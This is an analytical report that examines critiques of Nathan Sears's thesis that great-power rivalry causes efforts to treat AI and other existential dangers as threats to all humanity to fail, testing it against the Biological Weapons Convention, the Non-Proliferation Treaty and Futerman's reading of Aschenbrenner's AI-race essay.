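# Does great-power rivalry defeat attempts to treat AI as a threat to all humanity? The critiques of the thesis

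## The thesis and the terms it uses

The rivalry thesis holds that governments do so little about dangers that could destroy all of humanity because competition between great powers leads each of them to treat such a danger as a matter of its own national security. Each then fears its rival more than the danger they share, and the shared danger persists. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears developed the argument in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, with atomic energy, biological weapons and artificial intelligence as his main cases. Others have since applied it to the race between the United States and China to build advanced AI, where the worry is loss of control, an outcome in which people can no longer direct or stop the systems.

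### Securitization

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts extraordinary measures against it. The idea comes from Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations. In the late 1980s he proposed studying what people do when they call something a matter of security, rather than treating a threat as simply a fact, as everyday speech does. He developed this into a full theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and their approach is known as the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that an issue can stand in one of three positions. In the first, politics ignores it. In the second, legislatures debate it and governments spend money on it under the usual rules. In the third, somebody tries to securitize it by presenting it as an urgent threat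 to survival, and if that works, the usual rules no longer apply to it.

The lockdowns of 2020 are a familiar example. A head of government told the country that a new virus would kill many people and overwhelm the hospitals. The head of government is the securitizing actor. The population is the referent object, the theory's term for whatever the speaker presents as threatened and in need of protection. Parliament and the public are the audience, and the order to stay at home is the extraordinary measure. Influenza kills many people every winter, but hardly any government could have issued such an order in an ordinary winter and kept its authority. The difference lay partly in the virus and partly in what people with authority said about it and what everybody else was willing to accept.

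Wæver borrowed the core of this from the philosophy of language. A person who says "I promise" makes a promise by saying so, and an introductory text from E-International Relations gives betting and naming a ship as other examples of doing something by saying it. Calling an issue a threat to survival is the same kind of act, except that it needs other people's cooperation. Juha Vuori (2024) writes in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* that the audience must go along with it, or at least not oppose it. Vuori adds that one audience may give moral support while another has the power to authorize action. For example, the leader of a protest movement can convince thousands of people that an issue is a matter of survival and still gain no new powers to act on it.

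Scholars in this tradition mainly study whether an audience accepts a claim of danger, rather than whether the danger is as great as the speaker claims. They do not assume that acceptance leads to a good result. According to Vuori, the American-led war on terror won wide acceptance abroad, but the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then revealed the limits of American dominance. Many of these scholars distrust the practice of presenting issues as threats to survival. Wæver preferred "less security, more politics", because talk of survival tends to shut down argument about what to do.

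### From the state to humanity

The Copenhagen School at first worked mostly at the scale of states and nations. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) explains that this was because groups of that size easily construct one another as threats, whereas a speaker who wants to protect a single individual, or the international system as a whole, has trouble finding an audience. The article uses the term macrosecuritization for securitization whose referent object is larger than a state. It proposes four instances, which Vuori examines in Chinese politics: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror.

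Buzan and Wæver sorted macrosecuritization claims by the kind of universal appeal the speaker makes. A speaker may defend an ideology as the best condition for everyone, as Marxists and Christians have done, or assert the superior rights of one group over the rest, as the Nazis did. Others defend international institutions such as state sovereignty, or warn of a physical threat to humanity or the planet, such as nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic. Only claims about a physical threat are about protecting all of humanity from a danger everyone faces. The Cold War was also a macrosecuritization, but it set one half of the world against the other. From here on, this report uses the word in Sears's narrower sense, for threats to the survival of all humanity.

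Sears's argument depends on a disadvantage that speakers face when they appeal to humanity. Vuori observes that most states have laws for national emergencies, while nothing comparable exists for global ones. A government gains powers by declaring a national emergency, but an international declaration of a climate emergency mostly records that the threat is serious. It is also clear whose security national security protects. People who speak for the world's security often conceal whose interests they serve, and rival governments have good reason to look for those interests. The proposed remedy may also require states to give up something they value. Campaigners against nuclear weapons have asked governments to surrender part of their sovereignty, which no ordinary appeal to national security would do.

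### Sears and his question

Sears taught international relations in Quito for four years, returned to Canada in 2016 for his doctorate, and spent a year in the foresight division of the Canadian foreign ministry, according to the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. He defended the dissertation in October 2022, according to *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). In March 2023 he died in a fire in Montréal, aged 35, a day after presenting the theory at the main conference in his field. He had hoped to turn the theory into a book.

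His earlier papers help explain the dissertation. Sears (2020) argued in *Existential Security* that security policy should take humankind as its referent object, and warned that applying the idea of national security to threats against humanity could make those threats worse. In another paper he defined great powers as states whose national capabilities amount to an existential threat to humanity, instead of using the usual measures of armies and economies. He measured eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that only China, Russia and the United States qualified.

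Sears was more hopeful about security than Wæver and the other scholars whose theory he borrowed. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit him with bringing an explicit theory of security into the study of existential risk, where other writers had left the word undefined or assumed that security was self-evidently good. They also find that he gave a largely positive account of security, as both attainable and desirable. He wanted governments to treat threats to humanity as emergencies, and he asked why they so rarely do.

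The dissertation examines why great powers have agreed that some dangers to humanity, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, warrant extraordinary action, but have failed to agree on others, such as climate change. In the tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge who knew Sears, called this "an excellent puzzle". The puzzle is useful because an answer has to account for both outcomes, and a general appeal to human short-sightedness or the selfishness of states would explain only the failures.

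### Two framings and three conditions

In the abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argues that no world authority has the standing to speak for humanity or the means to protect it, so the great powers decide between them whether anyone treats a danger to humanity as an emergency. He argues that states can take extraordinary action if the great powers reach a consensus, but that attempts to treat the danger as an emergency fail if those powers remain rivals on the issue.

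Whether the great powers reach a consensus depends on how they see the danger, and Sears held that two ways of seeing it compete for their attention. He called them "humanity securitization" and "national securitization"; this report calls them the humanity framing and the national security framing. Gideon Futerman, who also works on existential risk, set out the contrast in a 2024 summary of the dissertation. In the humanity framing, humankind needs protection from the technology itself, and the remedy is mutual restraint, which may mean limits on sovereignty. In the national security framing, a state needs protection from a rival that might get the technology first or use it better, so the remedy is military strength, deterrence and a favourable balance of power.

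Sears named three conditions that decide which framing prevails among the great powers:

- the stability of the distribution of power in the international system;
- the power and interests of the domestic actors who try to persuade the state, such as scientists, armed services and government agencies;
- the beliefs and perceptions of political leaders about threats.

Futerman's case for 1942 to 1946, the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, suggests how these factors might combine. In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not yet have one, so the distribution of power was about to shift. Inside the United States, scientists who had worked on the bomb argued for international control, but in Futerman's summary the advocates of the national security framing outmanoeuvred them. Leaders on each side had to judge what the other would do with a monopoly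 or a head start. The Soviet Union refused to give up building a bomb until the United States gave up its own, and the American proposal for an international authority, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because of that refusal.

The direction of cause and effect is less clear than the label "rivalry thesis" suggests. Rivalry is not one of the three conditions. In the paper's abstract, the national security framing wins first, and rivalry then leads the great powers to put national power ahead of human survival. A quick paraphrase tends to reverse this, so that rivalry makes the framing win. Each probably reinforces the other. But a treaty between bitter rivals would be much stronger evidence against the paraphrase than against the abstract's version, which allows rivals to cooperate wherever the humanity framing prevails.

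### The five premises

The argument is easier to test in pieces. Stated as steps, with the application to AI included, it runs as follows:

- **P1.** Only great powers can act for humanity.
- **P2.** The humanity framing and the national security framing compete.
- **P3.** Under great-power rivalry, the national security framing tends to win.
- **P4.** When it wins, states do not adequately reduce the danger.
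- **P5.** Advanced AI resembles the earlier cases closely enough for the same thing to happen.

P1 follows almost directly from Sears's definition of a great power as a state that could destroy humanity, since an agreement on restraint would be worth little without such states. The premise is weaker as a claim about who can start a macrosecuritization. Atomic scientists have been warning the world through their Doomsday Clock for decades, and Vuori counts them among the non-state actors who attempt macrosecuritization. Sears can grant this and answer that such attempts remain only warnings until a great power takes them up. AI companies are a harder problem for him because they build the technology themselves.

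P2 is a claim about priorities. Two framings can appear in the same speech and still compete when a government must choose between restraint and a lead over its rival. P2 depends on that choice coming up often, because the competition between the framings hardly matters if protecting the nation usually protects humanity too.

P3 includes the word "tends" because it is a claim about frequency. P4 connects the framing to the result. Here Sears used his own term, "macrosecuritization failure", for cases in which a credible actor presents something as a threat to humanity and states do not do enough to reduce it. Whether a case counts as a failure therefore depends heavily on how much action is considered enough.

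P5 has an odd status because Sears already used AI as evidence for the theory, even though the case has not ended. AI is one of the dissertation's three main case studies, dated "2014-present". An unfinished case can show which framing is ahead but not the final outcome, so the argument about AI has to rely on its similarity to atomic energy and biological weapons.

Refuting any one of the five claims stops the argument from reaching AI, but how much else is lost depends on the claim. Without P5, Sears still has an explanation of the twentieth century, whereas without P4 he has only a history of how governments talk, which gives no particular reason for alarm.

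### The thesis at its strongest

The thesis is easy to refute if it means that rivalry always prevents cooperation, since rivals have signed arms control treaties. It is much harder to dismiss as a claim that rivalry puts pressure on leaders to keep developing AI. Even leaders who are intelligent, care about human survival and fully believe the warning can give in to that pressure.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader accepts that unrestrained development of a technology carries a ten per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone. If only her state holds back, the chance falls to nine per cent. If the rival holds back too, it falls to one per cent. Holding back alone lowers the risk by only one percentage point, which she must weigh against almost certainly falling behind the rival. The other eight points depend on the rival, and the national security framing gives her every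 reason to expect the worst from it. If the rival's leader reasons the same way, both states press on and the chance stays at ten per cent, although both leaders would have preferred one per cent. This is close to what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make another less safe, so both arm.

This trap arises when a threat to humanity is also useful against a rival. An asteroid on course for the Earth would not create it, because the asteroid would give no state an advantage over another, and governments could presumably work together to stop it even if they detested each other. Atomic bombs were useful against rivals, and some governments thought biological weapons were too. Advanced AI fits the description unusually well, if the people who expect the most from it are right, because the same system promises military and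 economic advantage and carries the risk of loss of control. States usually respond to a national threat by building more capability, which in this case is itself the hazard. P5 is most persuasive here, and it does not require AI to resemble a bomb in any other respect.

The thesis in this form also accounts for the agreements. When the great powers come to see a danger as shared, or when nobody gains much by pressing on, the pressure eases and they can act. So the argument leaves room for choice. Sears evidently thought so too, since his conditions include domestic politics and the beliefs of individual leaders, both of which people can change.

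This moderation makes the thesis hard to refute. It claims only a tendency, so no single counterexample can disprove it, and because each of its three conditions can point in either direction, defenders can easily explain a surprising case afterwards. The thesis is of little use as a guide to AI unless they say in advance which way the conditions point.

### Futerman's application to AI

Futerman summarized the dissertation as part of an attack on "Situational Awareness", a long essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could arrive within the decade, and that the United States government would end up running a national effort to build it, which he called "the Project". He wanted the United States to build superintelligence before China did.

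Futerman read the essay as a nearly pure case of the national security framing. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", he found that one clearly referred to the risk AI poses to humankind and three described an "existential race" with China. He quoted the line "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win." Aschenbrenner said the scenario that kept him up at night was China or another adversary stealing the crucial model on the eve of an explosive advance in AI. In Sears's terms, the referent object is the United States and the threat is China, whereas in the humanity framing the threat would be superintelligence itself.

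The word counts are only suggestive. They measure emphasis in an essay addressed largely to American policy makers, and a writer who wanted governments to take loss of control seriously might choose the same words for that audience. Futerman conceded that Aschenbrenner did not write as a simple nationalist. Aschenbrenner spoke of a duty to the free world and to all of humanity, and he seemed to believe that an American lead would be good for everyone. Buzan and Wæver would recognize this as a universal appeal of the ideological kind. Futerman answered that the Cold War relied on the same sort of appeal, which in practice was hard to distinguish from defending one's own side.

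His larger claim was that the essay could help bring about the race it described. He drew on the Copenhagen School's central idea that declaring something a matter of national survival is itself an action, and that if enough people in power accept the declaration, they will behave as rivals whether or not the other side is racing. He thought writers on AI safety might well have such influence because they form an epistemic community, a network of experts whose shared knowledge gives them influence over policy. In his reading of the record, such communities had some success in getting governments to treat the ozone hole and nuclear winter as threats to humanity.

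Futerman concluded that once governments see AI as a contest for survival, they will not consider a moratorium or a single international project, since both require trusting a rival they have just declared a mortal danger. Aschenbrenner's answer was that the United States could build up a lead and then use some of it to work on safety. Futerman doubted that a state in that frame of mind would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. He pointed to the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed they were behind. He also argued that if superintelligence is so expensive that only a government in fear for its survival would pay for it, then stoking that fear shortens the time left for everybody.

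The historical examples are stronger evidence than the word counts because they concern what states did with a lead. But there are only two, and Futerman picked them to make his point.

Another of Futerman's arguments fits badly with the theory he was applying. Aschenbrenner had suggested that superintelligence could overcome even nuclear deterrence. Futerman replied that a nuclear power that saw this coming might strike first, so the United States and China could each prefer a world in which neither builds it. This is a sensible argument for restraint, and it rests entirely on national survival. If it is sound, the two framings can sometimes support the same policy, and P2 needs qualifying. Whether Futerman was right to advise people in AI safety against the national security framing is still disputed.

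Aschenbrenner is also only one author. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied a broader sample of twenty-five statements about AI in the United States from government agencies, scientific and technical organizations and the media. They found two dominant ways of talking about AI as a security issue, one of which centres on threats from concrete adversaries. This lends some support to the idea that rival framings coexist for AI as they did for atomic energy. It does not establish that the adversarial framing is winning, which is what P3 would predict.

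### Where the objections strike

Few scholars have published objections to Sears by name. Belfield raised two in his tribute, as questions he would have liked to put to his friend. He doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and went on to run the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thought the control of anti-ballistic missiles was an excellent example of great-power consensus.

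Writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) finds that national security and the security of humanity are often intertwined, because a state that neglects the threat to humanity undermines its own survival. This finding counts against P2. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) uses the atomic bomb to show how a dangerous technology gets adopted and then locked in, which makes timing a possible explanation alongside rivalry. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, studied nuclear weapons and climate change and concluded that policy makers are inclined to "eternalize" such threats, which would presumably reduce urgency even without a rival.

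The remaining objections are standard arguments in international relations that apply to Sears's thesis, although their proponents did not have him in mind. The largest group comes from realists, who explain what states do by power and fear, and from institutionalists, who explain it by what states gain and lose and by the rules that make cooperation worthwhile.

| Objection | Premise it attacks | Where it comes from |
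|---|---|---|
| The definition of failure is circular | P4 | Standard point about method |
| Rivals sometimes cooperate, so rivalry does not settle the outcome | P3 | Belfield, against Sears by name |
| The cases are badly chosen or wrongly scored | P3, P4, P5 | Belfield, by name, on biological weapons; otherwise standard |
| Scientists, companies and smaller states matter too | P1, P5 | Standard; Vuori on non-state actors |
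| Power, fear and the difficulty of inspection explain the record without any framing | P2, P3 | Standard realist argument |
| Costs, benefits and rules explain the record better | P3 | Standard institutionalist argument |
| Timing matters: technologies lock in, and leaders put distant dangers off | P3 | *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*; Uchaev and Kvartalnov |
| A national security framing can bring serious attention to catastrophe | P2, P4 | Lewis-Jones, on nuclear weapons; the debate over Futerman's advice |

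## What counts as failure

### The result inside the definition

P4 is the claim that when the national security framing wins, states do not adequately reduce the danger. Sears built a standard of adequacy into his main term, macrosecuritization failure. In the definition Futerman quotes, someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as a threat to humanity's existence and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action. The failure occurs if states then do too little to lessen or remove the danger and "ensure the security of humankind".

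Macrosecuritization failure therefore means, in part, an insufficient response. Saying that it leaves humanity in danger is like saying that an unsuccessful treatment leaves the patient ill. No counterexample is possible, because a case in which the danger went away would not count as a failure.

Readers noticed this when Futerman published his summary in 2024. He had written that a victory for the national security framing is "definitionally" dangerous if it leads to macrosecuritization failure. A commenter objected, "You can't prove facts about the world by definition." Futerman admitted that he had put it badly. He replied that the claim to dispute was whether the national security framing causes macrosecuritization failure, since the bad outcome is part of the definition. He also called the definition "quite slippery" and said he could imagine cases in which macrosecuritization fails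 and states act effectively anyway. The commenter still thought that such a definition would confuse any discussion of the subject.

Futerman's defence is partly right. The claim that "the national security framing tends to produce macrosecuritization failure" is about causes, and it could be false. Similarly, a doctor who reports that treatment usually fails when it starts late tells her colleagues something useful, even though "fails" already implies a sick patient.

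But the claim is informative only if researchers can tell which framing won without looking at the outcome. Suppose a historian sees an arms race and concludes that the national security framing must have prevailed, because otherwise the states would not have armed. She has inferred the cause from its supposed effect, so her case can't count as evidence that the framing produces arms races. She needs evidence from before the outcome, such as cabinet minutes or instructions to negotiators.

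The word "consensus" has a similar problem. Sears's abstract, reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes great power consensus or rivalry as "the central dynamic behind the success or failure of macrosecuritization". But a consensus among great powers that a danger to humanity warrants extraordinary action is already most of what success means, so the explanation has to come from his three conditions (the distribution of power, domestic actors and leaders' beliefs), which historians can study separately from the result.

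The definition also contains several standards. A treaty that halves a danger has reduced it without neutralizing it, and hardly any treaty could ensure the security of humankind. Two scholars using Sears's definition could therefore judge the same agreement differently, one as a success and the other as a failure.

### Acceptance and danger

This problem can be fixed by asking separately whether the great powers accepted the humanity framing and whether the danger fell. P4 then becomes the testable claim that the danger falls less often, or by less, where the national security framing prevails than where the humanity framing does. Four cases show the possible combinations.

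| | The danger fell | The danger did not fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers accepted the humanity framing** | The ozone treaty of 1987 | The Biological Weapons Convention, judged by the Soviet programme that followed |
| **Great powers did not accept it** | US–Soviet cuts in nuclear arsenals | International control of atomic energy, 1946 |

The ozone treaty and the failure to control atomic energy are what the rivalry thesis predicts. Of the other two cases, nuclear cuts without a shared humanity framing count directly against P4, because they suggest that states can reduce a danger for other reasons. A treaty that the great powers accept and one of them then secretly violates does not contradict P4, because P4 does not cover what happens after acceptance, but it does weaken the case for wanting acceptance. If dangers persist about as often with a humanity framing as without one, the framing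 makes little difference.

Whether the danger "fell" also depends on whether we compare it with its level before the agreement or with the level it would have reached without one. A danger can grow after an agreement and still be smaller than it would have been otherwise. The first comparison needs only estimates from before and after, while the second requires a guess about what would have happened without the agreement. Defenders of a disappointing treaty will naturally prefer the second, and sometimes they will be right, but they should have to state their guess.

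### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but, as NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) points out, left states free to develop, produce and stockpile them. The United States and the Soviet Union both had biological weapons programmes in November 1969, when President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its weapons whatever the Soviet Union did.

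Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, had a part in that decision. He had advised the American government on arms control since 1963 and knew Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, from Harvard. He argued to Kissinger that a country with nuclear weapons did not need germ weapons, and that American research would mainly show poorer states how to get a cheap means of mass killing.

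The advice to Kissinger was about American security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly argue that the United States gave up biological weapons to keep them from spreading to its adversaries, and that the risk of biological attack fell for everyone. But in public, Nixon warned of global epidemics and harm to future generations, which is much closer to framing the weapons as a threat to all humanity. Two researchers could therefore disagree about which framing had won if one coded only the speech and the other only the advice.

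The treaty followed in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) describes it as the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It now has 190 member states, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. But it has no system for verifying that members comply. Smithson (2025) reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that many governments think verification is impossible, because the fermenters that make medicines, dairy products and beer could also produce biological agents, and a weapons laboratory looks much like any other from outside and not very different from inside. Governments are still arguing about how to strengthen the treaty. A working group on the question ended its sixth session in August 2025 with progress on a draft report, according to Saric,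 Invernizzi and colleagues (2025) in *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*.

The Soviet leadership had already decided to cheat. By Smithson's account, it issued a secret decree in 1971 to start a modern biological weapons programme, and in 1973 it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that ran much of the work. The programme eventually employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Among other things, its scientists bred a strain of anthrax resistant to ten antibiotics and spliced genes from viruses into plague bacteria. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a further five-year plan costing a billion dollars. No senior defector got out until 1989.

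Smithson also reports that managers told recruits at the second of four levels of secrecy that their research would serve only as a defence against an aggressive American weapons programme, although the United States had renounced such weapons in 1969. Recruits did not learn that the work was offensive until the third level. So managers used the national security framing inside the Soviet programme while Soviet diplomats supported the treaty abroad.

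Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count about two dozen countries that have had organized biological weapons programmes since 1900. The number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and has since fallen to a historically low level. In April 2025 the American government judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes. The total would still be low if it included Iran and China, about which the government had lesser concerns.

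The verdict on the treaty changes with the test:

| Test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Did the great powers publicly agree on an extraordinary measure? | The United States and the Soviet Union signed a ban on a whole class of weapons | Success |
| Did they carry it out? | The United States had renounced its weapons; the Soviet Union expanded its programme | Failure on the Soviet side |
| Was the danger lower in the 1980s than in 1970? | Smithson's account of larger facilities and engineered pathogens | Probably a failure |
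| Is the danger lower now than in the late 1970s? | Cross and Carus count fewer state programmes | Probably a success |
| Did the response ensure humanity's security? | No verification, and suspected programmes remain | Failure |

It is hard to tell which test Sears applied. Belfield took him to be counting the treaty as a success, and Futerman listed biological weapons among the successful or semi-successful cases. But the abstract introduces the convention as one of three case studies of "macrosecuritization (failure)", and the brackets leave open whether it was a success or a failure. The abstract also dates the case from 1968 to 1972, which suits a study of how the great powers came to agree, but Biopreparat did not yet exist in 1972. A researcher who stops in 1972 can say a good deal about acceptance but very little about whether the response was sufficient, which is the criterion in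 Sears's definition.

Sears's defenders could answer that the Soviet Union never accepted the humanity framing and only pretended to. The treaty would then count as a failure, like the attempt to control atomic energy, and would support the thesis. The decree of 1971 came before the signature, so it is evidence of the leadership's intentions that is independent of the later cheating. If the cheating were the only evidence of pretence, this answer would be circular. The motives Smithson reports also fit the thesis. She places the programme within a Cold War arms race, and Biopreparat's director described biological weapons as a surprise advantage at a tiny fraction of the cost of other arms.

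I think this is the best reading of the case for Sears, but it takes away one of his few agreements. He asked why great powers act on some dangers and not others, and that question is somewhat less interesting if one of the actions was partly a fraud.

Cross and Carus give framing a much smaller role. They argue that biological weapons have little use on the battlefield, and that states readily ban weapons that seem useless, especially if they gain diplomatic credit for it. In their view, international norms help to support the ban but cannot explain why so few states have programmes. Their count of programmes can include only those that have been discovered. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies can rarely detect small ones, and that American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme. Still, the number of known programmes is some evidence, and it peaked too late for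 the treaty alone to explain the trend.

If Cross and Carus are right, the convention gives little reason to expect similar restraint on AI, because governments expect AI to be extremely useful. Even the restraint on biological weapons might weaken if they became more useful. The Hoover Institution (2025) warns that genetic differences might one day let an attacker target one person or group and spare others, which would undermine one of Nixon's three reasons for giving them up.

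### Whether acceptance would be good

So far, acceptance of the humanity framing has counted as the desirable result. Hobson and Corry question this in their response to Sears's 2020 article, asking whether "existential security", his term for a policy that protects humankind as a whole, would safeguard humanity or globalize power.

Hobson and Corry's first concern is who gets to define humanity. People who claimed to speak for humanity have often excluded others as "savages" who belonged with nature. Even a definition that includes everybody can hide large differences, since some countries produce most of a danger while others are most exposed to it. A government that says what humanity needs may be describing its own needs, and Hobson and Corry warn of "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

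Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border, whereas a risk is a condition that might lead to harm later. Emergency powers against an invading army can end when the army leaves, but powers against everything that might one day destroy civilization have no natural end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", the idea that some future invention could make civilization very easy to destroy. They say this idea leads to surveillance of the whole planet and policing people before they commit any crime.

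Finally, Hobson and Corry doubt that the language of security can be moved so easily from the state to the planet. Wæver's theory described security as twentieth-century states practised it, with sovereignty and an external enemy. Sears assumed that the logic would stay the same when humanity took the state's place. Hobson and Corry think the old practices might carry over too, leaving existential security to a global security elite within the existing international hierarchy.

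The argument is mostly conceptual. Hobson and Corry describe no campaign against a threat to human survival that produced this kind of power. Their nearest precedent is the wars that liberal states have justified as protecting human life, but those wars had different aims. The Biological Weapons Convention suggests the opposite worry, because its members gave one another so little power to inspect that the Soviet Union could hide a programme with tens of thousands of staff.

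Stronger inspection might have exposed it. After the Gulf War of 1990–1991, as Smithson recounts, United Nations inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme and forced the government to admit it had made such weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war, and no great power has opened its laboratories to inspectors on those terms. This supports Hobson and Corry's point about hierarchy, but it also shows the risk of taking their advice too far, since a treaty that gives nobody intrusive powers may not restrain the states that matter most.

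Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells look for a way to take the danger seriously without declaring an emergency. In American statements they found both a language of threats from adversaries, which justifies exceptional measures, and a language of risks, which supports precautions and safety margins. They coded the themes in each document. A 2019 report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the President and Congress, mentioned China 696 times, and regulation made up about 3 per cent of its codes. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, regulation made up about 20 per cent.

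One of their findings creates a further problem for Sears's definition. They examined three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, and found that the scientists treated humanity as the thing in need of protection but asked for regulation and research instead of extraordinary measures. Sears's definition requires an offer of survival through extraordinary action, so it is unclear whether such statements count as attempts at macrosecuritization. If governments followed the scientists' advice and the danger fell, the result would be hard to classify under the theory.

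Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks allows more lasting and cooperative policy than identifying threats, and they hope that AI will eventually become a matter for ordinary politics. They acknowledge that constant talk of risk can make people feel permanently insecure, and that cooperation between rival governments would still require trust. They also concede that a system for registering, monitoring and controlling every AI model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

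Their method can show how institutions talk about AI, but not which way of talking leads to safer AI. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which also complicates their preference for ordinary politics. Ordinary politics lets the next government discard a good policy as easily as it can correct a bad one.

Sears died before either article appeared, so his reply has to come from his earlier work. He claimed only that a victory for the humanity framing "can open space" for great power consensus, and a treaty that later disappoints does not refute that. This could answer the charge of circularity. He could also separate acceptance from danger without giving up his three conditions.

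Sears would probably have told Hobson and Corry that he never proposed a planetary police force. In the 2020 article where he set out existential security, he relied on mutual restraint and resilience by nation states and global institutions. That is fairly close to what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want. Lewis-Jones, who defends existential security for nuclear weapons, likewise emphasizes better relations between great powers and a move towards "common security".

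Sears had already conceded a good deal on who speaks for humanity. In September 2020 he discussed an article on race and ideas of apocalypse with Belfield, who quotes his reflections. Sears asked who defines humanity and for what purpose, and admitted that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference". He wrote that different communities might fear different threats and want different responses, so making existential risk a global priority "demands a truly global discussion". This answer is generous, but it is in tension with P1, since his theory leaves the decision to three great powers.

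## Whether rivalry settles the outcome

P3 is the claim that under great-power rivalry the national security framing tends to win. A critic could object that this is deterministic, because it means that once two great powers are rivals, governments have no real choice and the efforts of diplomats and campaigners make no difference. This is a standard objection to theories that explain states' behavior by the international system. Belfield came closest to raising it against Sears by name when he asked about the control of anti-ballistic missiles.

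### How strong is the claim?

The thesis has a weak, a moderate and a strong reading, and the charge of determinism is fair only against the strong one.

| Reading | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency | Rivalry makes failure more likely | Failures about as common when the great powers are on good terms |
| Conditional | Rivalry brings failure unless named conditions hold | Success where the conditions are absent, or failure where they hold |
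| Guarantee | Rivalry always brings failure | A single success |

Sears treated failure as conditional, writing in his abstract that macrosecuritization fails "when these conditions favour" the national security framing. Two of his three conditions, domestic politics and leaders' beliefs, can change while the states remain rivals.

Belfield recalls that Sears was also proposing a paper with a gloomier title, "Artificial Intelligence and the Tragedy of Great Power Politics". The title echoes a book by John Mearsheimer, a realist who argues that great powers cannot escape competing for dominance. But a proposed title is weak evidence of what the paper would have argued.

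Popular versions of the thesis leave out its conditions. According to the Stimson Center's *Great Powers Have Lost the Plot* (2024), the world can continue "unbridled major power confrontation" or cooperate against existential threats, "but not both". This isn't fatalistic, because it treats confrontation as a choice, but it implies that the great powers cannot cooperate on such threats while the confrontation lasts. That amounts to saying that rivalry guarantees failure, qualified only by the word "unbridled".

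Hawks who say America must win the AI race and doves who say that rivalry rules out safety share the premise that rivalry is inevitable. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* criticizes two influential works on AI strategy for a similar assumption, that national security agencies will inevitably take a leading role in AI. The works are Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which proposes that great powers deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening sabotage.

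### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970. Under the treaty, only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The nuclear-weapon states that joined promised not to help anyone else get the bomb. All other members promised not to acquire one and to accept international inspection of their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Every member also promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament.

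Relations between the superpowers were bad at the time. More than half a million American troops were in Vietnam, fighting forces that the Soviet Union supplied. Seven weeks after the signing, Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia, and the United States Senate put off its vote on the treaty until March 1969. The United States had about 29,000 nuclear warheads, and the Soviet Union had more than 9,000, about twice as many as it had five years earlier.

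The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated because each wanted to keep the bomb from third parties. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Soviet leaders especially feared a West German bomb. The talks moved forward once the Americans gave up a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet in which West Germany would have had a share. In August 1967 the two delegations in Geneva presented identical draft treaties.

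Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the few states that such bargains allow to keep a dangerous technology have a reason to stop everyone else from getting it. He adds that arms control generally does not happen "when it limits the power of the powerful". The treaty fits that pattern, since the superpowers gave up very little. Despite their promise to negotiate, their combined arsenals grew from roughly 39,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in 1986.

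The treaty is enough to refute the guarantee reading, and Sears himself counted non-proliferation among the successes. It is a weaker counterexample to P3, which is about which framing wins. The preamble refers to "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind", but the terms look like a bargain between two armed states that disadvantaged the unarmed ones. If so, the national security framing won in both governments and the rivals cooperated anyway. That would weaken P4, which links that framing to inadequate action, but not P3.

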